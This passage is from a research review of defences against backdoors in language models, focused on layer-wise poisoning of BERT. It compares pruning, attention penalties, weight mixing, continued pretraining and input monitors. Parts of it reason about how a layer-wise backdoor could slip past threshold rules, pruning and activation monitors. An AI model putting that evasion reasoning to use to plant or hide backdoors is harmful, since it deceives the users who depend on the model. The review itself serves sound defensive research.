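Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, write that this method is ineffective against backdoors in the lower layers, such as LWP. They didn't test this claim, and their experiments don't include LWP. The claim is plausible because the trigger's signal would remain in the lower layers, and clean training could connect the new top layers to it, as it can with a new classification head. But the new layers also receive the vectors of all the other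 tokens and might learn to judge sentiment from those, so the trigger could stop flipping some predictions.

Chapagain and colleagues tested a milder version of the same idea, along with five other ways of pruning (removing) attention heads. They assume that later layers are more prone to backdoors, so their layer-wise method removes 20% of the heads in the early layers and up to 80% in the later ones. In a model with 12 heads per layer, it removes about two heads from layer 1 and nine or ten from layer 12. The user needs only clean labelled data.

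Layer-wise pruning was tested on two backdoors, neither of them LWP. When the trigger was a sentence structure, layer-wise pruning lowered the LFR from 41.7% to 37.4%, while pruning the least important heads regardless of layer lowered it to 31.7%. When the trigger was a writing style, layer-wise pruning lowered the LFR from 35.4% to 33.0%, the weakest result of the six methods. So favouring the upper layers brought no visible benefit, even against backdoors that nobody had deliberately placed in the lower layers. LWP should be even harder to defend against, since one surviving head in layer 1 that attends to "cf" is enough to put the trigger's signal into the [CLS] vector.

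Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Form*, leave the lower layers alone altogether. Their method works on large decoder models:

1. Train two copies of a clean base model on the same data, one with a backdoor and one without, and subtract their weights. Repeat this for several attacks and datasets, then combine the differences into a "prototype" of how backdoors change weights.
2. Subtract the base model from the suspicious model. At each layer $\ell$, measure the cosine similarity $s_\ell$ between this change and the prototype.
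3. Find the lowest layer at which the similarity jumps, and protect every layer below it.
4. From that boundary upwards, split each weight change into separate components and shrink the ones that align with the prototype.

A layer counts as the boundary if it meets two conditions,

$$s_\ell \ge \mu + \kappa\sigma \quad\text{and}\quad s_\ell - s_{\ell-1} \ge \varepsilon\sigma,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the similarity over the lowest few layers, and the defender chooses $\kappa$ and $\varepsilon$.

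The rule assumes the lowest layers are clean and uses them to set its threshold, so LWP could break it by changing those layers. Suppose they normally have a mean similarity of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.01. With $\kappa = 3$, any layer above 0.08 meets the first condition. If LWP raises the mean to 0.30 and the standard deviation to 0.05, the threshold becomes 0.45, and an upper layer at 0.40 passes as clean. The defender does no better if LWP's changes don't resemble the prototype, because the lower layers then score low and the method protects them.

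This is inference, because the four attacks in Chen and colleagues' main comparison don't include LWP. Chen and colleagues report attack success rates below 10% on models of 7 and 8 billion weights, using a clean base model and public datasets but not the trigger or any data from the user's task. They spare the lower layers partly because heavy changes there can make a model's output incoherent, a risk that doesn't depend on where backdoors are.

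The upper-layer assumption can fail without LWP too. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Removing Backdoors in Pre-trained Models by Regularized Continual Pre-training*, studied three attacks that poison BERT without knowing the user's task. POR and NeuBA train BERT to give a fixed output vector whenever a trigger appears, while BadPre trains it to predict random words in triggered text. None of the three applies a loss at the lower layers. As a baseline defence, Zhu and colleagues set the first half of the last layer's feed-forward module to zero and then fine-tuned the model on SST-2. The most effective trigger still had an ASR of 100% for POR and NeuBA, and 22% for BadPre.

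### Defences that can change every layer

PURE comes from Zhao, Xu and Yuan (2024), in *Defense against Backdoor Attack on Pre-trained Language Models via Head Pruning*. They first poisoned BERT with four rare words, fine-tuned it on clean reviews and looked at the last layer. In five of its 12 heads, the trigger "bb" took over 90% of the attention that [CLS] pays to the text. To measure such concentration, they used the variance of the attention weights $a_j$ over the $n$ tokens:

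$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(a_j - \frac{1}{n}\right)^2 .$$

The variance of [CLS]'s attention weights is 0 if it attends to every token equally and $1/n$ if it attends to only one, which is 0.0039 for 256 tokens. One of the five heads scored above 0.0035 on triggered texts but below 0.0005 on clean ones. A head that spreads its attention almost evenly on clean text may therefore concentrate it when a trigger appears, and the user can look for such heads without knowing what the trigger is.

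PURE fine-tunes the downloaded model on clean data and ranks all 144 heads by their variance on clean text. It removes the lowest-ranked heads one by one until validation accuracy falls below 85%. It then returns to the downloaded weights, removes the same heads and fine-tunes again with an added penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{FT} + \mu \sum_{\ell=1}^{12} \lambda_\ell \sum_{h} \lVert A_h^\ell \rVert_2 ,$$

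where $A_h^\ell$ is the list of [CLS] attention weights in head $h$ of layer $\ell$, $\mu$ sets the overall strength and $\lambda_\ell$ the strength at each layer. For a text of four tokens, the length of this list is 0.5 if attention is even and 1 if it all goes to one token, so the penalty discourages the fixation on a single word that a rare-word trigger produces.

The procedure needs only clean labelled data and took about twice as long as ordinary fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues tested it against LWP with single-word triggers and compared it with raising the learning rate and with maximum-entropy fine-tuning. The table gives the LFR on SST-2, averaged over five runs.

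| Attacker's data | Attack | Ordinary fine-tuning, 2e-5 (%) | Fine-tuning at 5e-5 | Maximum entropy | PURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | BadNet | 83.2 | 38.5 | 20.1 | 9.5 |
| IMDB | LWP | 98.3 | 86.0 | 88.5 | 14.6 |
| Yelp | BadNet | 99.0 | 73.6 | 29.6 | 9.5 |
| Yelp | LWP | 99.8 | 97.2 | 99.9 | 16.9 |
| SST-2 | BadNet | 100 | 99.1 | 86.4 | 14.6 |
| SST-2 | LWP | 100 | 100 | 100 | 71.1 |

PURE nearly removed the LWP backdoor in the two realistic cases, where the attacker had only a proxy for the user's dataset. The poisoned models mislabelled triggered reviews at close to the 10.3% rate of an unpoisoned BERT that has been through PURE. PURE failed when the attacker had the user's dataset, though it still did far better than the other defences.

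Results on two other encoders were similar, with exceptions. On DistilBERT, a six-layer version of BERT, PURE left LWP at 18.6% with IMDB as proxy, 36.2% with Yelp and 76.2% with SST-2. On RoBERTa, the figures were 18.7%, 15.3% and 57.8%. With IMDB as proxy on RoBERTa, ordinary fine-tuning had already cut LWP to 18.1%, and PURE reduced it no further. BadNet kept 56.4% after the same fine-tuning, so LWP isn't always the more durable attack.

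PURE's two parts, an attention penalty and pruning, differ in how much they help against BadNet and LWP. With IMDB as proxy, the attention penalty alone cut BadNet's LFR to 9.7% but left LWP's at 83.6%. Pruning alone left LWP's LFR at 21.1% on average, with a standard deviation of 18.8 points between runs. With SST-2 as proxy, neither part alone was useful against LWP, leaving LFRs of 97.8% and 100%.

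The penalty might explain this, because Zhao and colleagues rescale the layer strengths $\lambda_\ell$ to run from 0 to 1, which leaves the layer whose heads have the highest average variance with no penalty. If LWP has planted a trigger detector in every layer, one unpenalised layer may be enough to preserve the backdoor. LWP's clean-text loss could also make the heads that detect the trigger harder to identify. It trains the lower layers to pick out words like "terrible", so these heads may be active on clean text as well, and PURE would keep them. Listing the heads that PURE removes from an LWP model would be an easy test of both ideas.

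**Maximum-entropy fine-tuning** updates every layer but did almost nothing against LWP in these tests. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Entropy Loss, the Silver Bullet Targeting Backdoor Attacks*, designed it to reverse the attacker's training. The user freezes the downloaded model and trains a classification head on clean data, then updates the model to make its predictions as uncertain as possible. For label probabilities $q_c$, uncertainty is the entropy

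$$H = -\sum_c q_c \log q_c ,$$

which for two labels is 0.06 when the model is 99% sure and reaches its maximum of 0.69 at 50% each. Training stops when the average [CLS] vectors for the two labels almost coincide, and ordinary fine-tuning then restores the model's accuracy. Clean labelled data are again the only requirement.

The likely weakness is that the entropy depends on the last layer's [CLS] vector. Changing the upper layers is enough to make those vectors the same, and the lower layers can still encode whether the text contains a trigger. When fine-tuning then teaches the upper layers to separate the labels again, they may learn to use that information again.

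Liu and colleagues didn't include LWP, but their results for other attacks partly fit this explanation. On SST-2, their method cut the ASR of BadNet to 19.5% and RIPPLe to 23.6%. RIPPLES and Yang and colleagues' three-word attack, which both replace trigger embeddings at the bottom of the network, still had ASRs of 82.3% and 62.5%. On a news-topic dataset, however, the same two attacks fell to 21.9% and 10.5%, so a backdoor near the input doesn't always survive.

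Maximum-entropy training can leave the backdoor more effective than ordinary fine-tuning does. In Zhao and colleagues' RoBERTa test with IMDB as the proxy dataset, LWP's LFR averaged 60.2% after maximum-entropy training, compared with 18.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. The standard deviation was 42 points, so the defence must have failed badly in some runs and worked in others.

**Mixing in clean weights** has produced the lowest figures for LWP relative to ordinary error. *Fine-mixing* assumes that the user has the official BERT weights, $w_{\text{pre}}$, and a suspicious model already trained for the task, $w_B$. It builds a new model weight by weight:

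$$w_{\text{mix}} = (1-m)\,w_{\text{pre}} + m\,w_B ,$$

where $m$ is 0 or 1, chosen at random for each weight. In a test on SST-2 with an ordinary trigger word, the best results came from keeping about 20% of the suspicious weights, which restores about 80% of the network, spread over all the layers. The user then fine-tunes the mixture on 64 clean examples.

The method treats embeddings separately because 64 examples will hardly ever contain the trigger. For each word, it measures how far the embedding has moved from the official one. It divides this distance by the logarithm of the word's frequency, because the embeddings of common words move a lot in any training, while those of rare words shouldn't. In one poisoned model, the trigger scored 0.44 and every other word scored less than 0.1. The method resets the 200 highest-scoring words to their official embeddings.

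Fine-mixing reduced the attack success rate of LWP with a trigger word from 100% to 15.8% on SST-2 and 24.0% on QNLI. The cleaned models' accuracies were 89.8% and 83.9%, so ordinary errors alone could produce flip rates of up to 20.4% and 32.3%, and the trigger may no longer have had any effect. A backdoor with an ordinary trigger word ended at 14.2% and 21.8%, so poisoning every layer hardly protected the backdoor.

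One variant keeps the weights that differ most from the official ones, instead of choosing them at random. Against this variant, LWP still had an attack success rate of 42.8% on SST-2, compared with 15.8% for the ordinary trigger word. This may be because LWP depends more on large weight changes. Another advantage of random selection is that an attacker can't predict which weights will survive.

**Continued pretraining** suits a user, or a site that hosts models, with no labelled data at all. RECIPE, the method that Zhu and colleagues propose, trains the downloaded model on plain text to predict hidden words, as in BERT's original pretraining, while shrinking some of its weights. It minimises

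$$\sum_{i=1}^{12} \lVert W_i \rVert_2 + \mathcal{L}_{PT},$$

where $W_i$ is the first matrix of layer $i$'s feed-forward module and $\mathcal{L}_{PT}$ is the pretraining loss. Weights that ordinary language needs get support from the second term. Weights that serve only the trigger get none, so they shrink.

Both the pretraining term and the shrinking term are necessary. Against the BadPre attack on SST-2, pretraining alone left the most effective trigger with an attack success rate (ASR) of 95.5%. Shrinking alone cut the ASR to 19.9%, but clean accuracy fell from 91.5% to 82.6%. Using both cut the ASR to 12.7% and kept clean accuracy at 90.1%. Against POR and NeuBA, the ASR fell from 100% to 15.2% and 12.3%, respectively. The main experiments used 20,000 texts, though 500 were enough against BadPre. The defence still worked when the attacker added the same shrinking term while poisoning.

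Zhu and colleagues didn't test RECIPE against LWP. RECIPE reaches all 12 layers, which is promising, but for BERT it freezes everything except a set of feed-forward matrices that make up a third of each layer's weights. The attention weights stay as the attacker left them. Attention first carries "cf" into the [CLS] vector, so some of LWP's signal might survive in the lowest layers. For RoBERTa, Zhu and colleagues left all the weights trainable and also shrank some of the attention matrices, so that version would be better to try against LWP.

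### Is a trigger at every layer easier to detect?

A user can also leave the weights unchanged and check each incoming text for signs of a trigger. PSIM, from the 2024 paper that compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, does this by measuring how confidently a second copy of the downloaded model classifies the text. The user trains this copy with a PEFT method on clean texts with random labels. The copy learns nothing useful about ordinary text, so it classifies such text with low confidence. But PEFT tends to preserve the backdoor, so the copy still gives a triggered text the target label with very high confidence.

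PSIM needs clean texts, but it doesn't need correct labels, a clean model or a known trigger. It works only while the backdoor survives, so LWP's durability should help the defender. This is an inference, because the paper's comparison included no attacks that used a per-layer loss.

*Fine-mixing* ran two other input tests on LWP, both of which use only the model's final output. STRIP alters a text repeatedly and checks whether the predicted label stays the same, as it usually does when the text contains a trigger. RAP adds a word chosen to lower the model's confidence on ordinary text, and flags texts where the confidence barely changes.

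| Defence on SST-2 | Ordinary trigger word: ASR (%) | Clean accuracy | LWP: ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 89.8 | 100 | 91.9 |
| STRIP | 11.0 | 75.1 | 28.6 | 90.1 |
| RAP | 14.9 | 84.5 | 18.7 | 89.1 |
| Fine-mixing | 14.2 | 89.5 | 15.8 | 89.8 |

STRIP seems weaker against LWP than against the ordinary trigger, but its lower figure for the ordinary trigger came with a loss of nearly 15 points of accuracy. RAP's results for the two differ by less than four points. Neither defence gives much evidence that LWP is especially easy or hard to detect from the model's final output.

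Monitors that look inside the network have more information to use than those that don't. BadActs records the normal range of neuron activations on clean text and treats values outside it as suspicious. Chen and colleagues class BadActs as a method that needs clean data from the user's own task.

Jin and colleagues instead compare attention heads with one another. When a backdoored Llama 2 model read ordinary text, the most similar 1% of head pairs had a cosine similarity of at least 0.915. With a BadNet trigger, that threshold rose to 0.992, presumably because many heads were attending to the same word. Their method treats such an input as a sign of a backdoor and uses it to find the suspicious heads. It then trains those heads to imitate the safe ones and fine-tunes the model on a few clean samples.

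In BERT, this defence cut BadNet's attack success rate on SST-2 from 99.7% to 11.2%, while PURE cut it to 17.0%. The defender needs the model's attention weights and gradients, and has to wait for a triggered input. The defence might detect LWP in more layers, but Jin and colleagues' experiments can't confirm that.

Comparing the [CLS] vectors layer by layer would test LWP most directly. From clean texts, the user computes the mean $m_\ell$ and covariance matrix $C_\ell$ of the vectors at each layer, and then scores a new text by

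$$d_\ell^2 = (h_\ell - m_\ell)^{\top} C_\ell^{-1} (h_\ell - m_\ell).$$

This distance measures a shift relative to how much clean vectors vary in that direction. If their standard deviation there is 0.1, a shift of 0.5 is five standard deviations, but if it is 1, the same shift is only half a standard deviation.

LWP should stand out on this measure in the lowest layers. Its loss makes layer 1's predictions far more confident for triggered texts than for ordinary ones, so a triggered text's [CLS] vector there must lie much further towards the target label than nearly any ordinary review's. The contrast should be weaker in the upper layers, because ordinary negative reviews also lie far in that direction.

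The monitor could also detect failed attacks, because the trigger's signal can remain in the lower layers even when the upper layers label the review correctly.

Checking more layers produces more false alarms. If each of 12 layers wrongly flags 1% of clean texts, independently of the others, the monitor flags 11.4% of them overall. Keeping the total at 1% requires a limit of about 0.08% per layer, which lets weaker triggers through.

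An attacker who expects such a monitor could also train the triggered vectors to stay within the normal range. In layer 1, this conflicts directly with LWP's own loss, so the attacker would have to accept a weaker signal there. The backdoor would then lose some of the protection against fine-tuning that the lower layers were supposed to provide.

### Checking the source and restoring the lower layers

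If an official copy of a model exists, checking where a download came from matters more than any of these tests. A user can compare the file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, with the correct one from the real publisher. A mismatch exposes a fake mirror of a standard model, whichever layer holds the backdoor. This doesn't help when an attacker offers a model supposedly specialised for some field, because such a model is meant to differ from the official one.

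Users of a specialised model built on BERT could measure how far each layer's weights have moved from the official ones. Ordinary fine-tuning usually changes the upper layers most, so unusually large changes near the input would be a warning sign. They wouldn't prove that the model has a backdoor, since further pretraining on medical or legal text might also change the lower layers. Li and colleagues don't report how far LWP moves each layer, so it's unclear how well this check would detect it.

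The user could also overwrite the embeddings and lower layers with the official ones and then fine-tune. This would remove whatever LWP had stored in those layers, and Hao and colleagues' reset experiment suggests that it would reduce accuracy only slightly. But LWP trains all 12 layers, so an upper layer might still recognise "cf" from that token's own vector. Fine-mixing is the closest test of this idea, but it succeeded by restoring weights at every depth, so its results don't establish whether restoring the lower layers alone would be enough.

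A user with trusted weights and plenty of labelled data doesn't need these defences. In the *Fine-mixing* experiments, the official BERT reached 92.3% accuracy when fine-tuned on the full SST-2 training set, 2.5 points more than the cleaned LWP model. With only 64 examples it reached 76.1%, so a suspicious model is worth cleaning only when labelled data is scarce.
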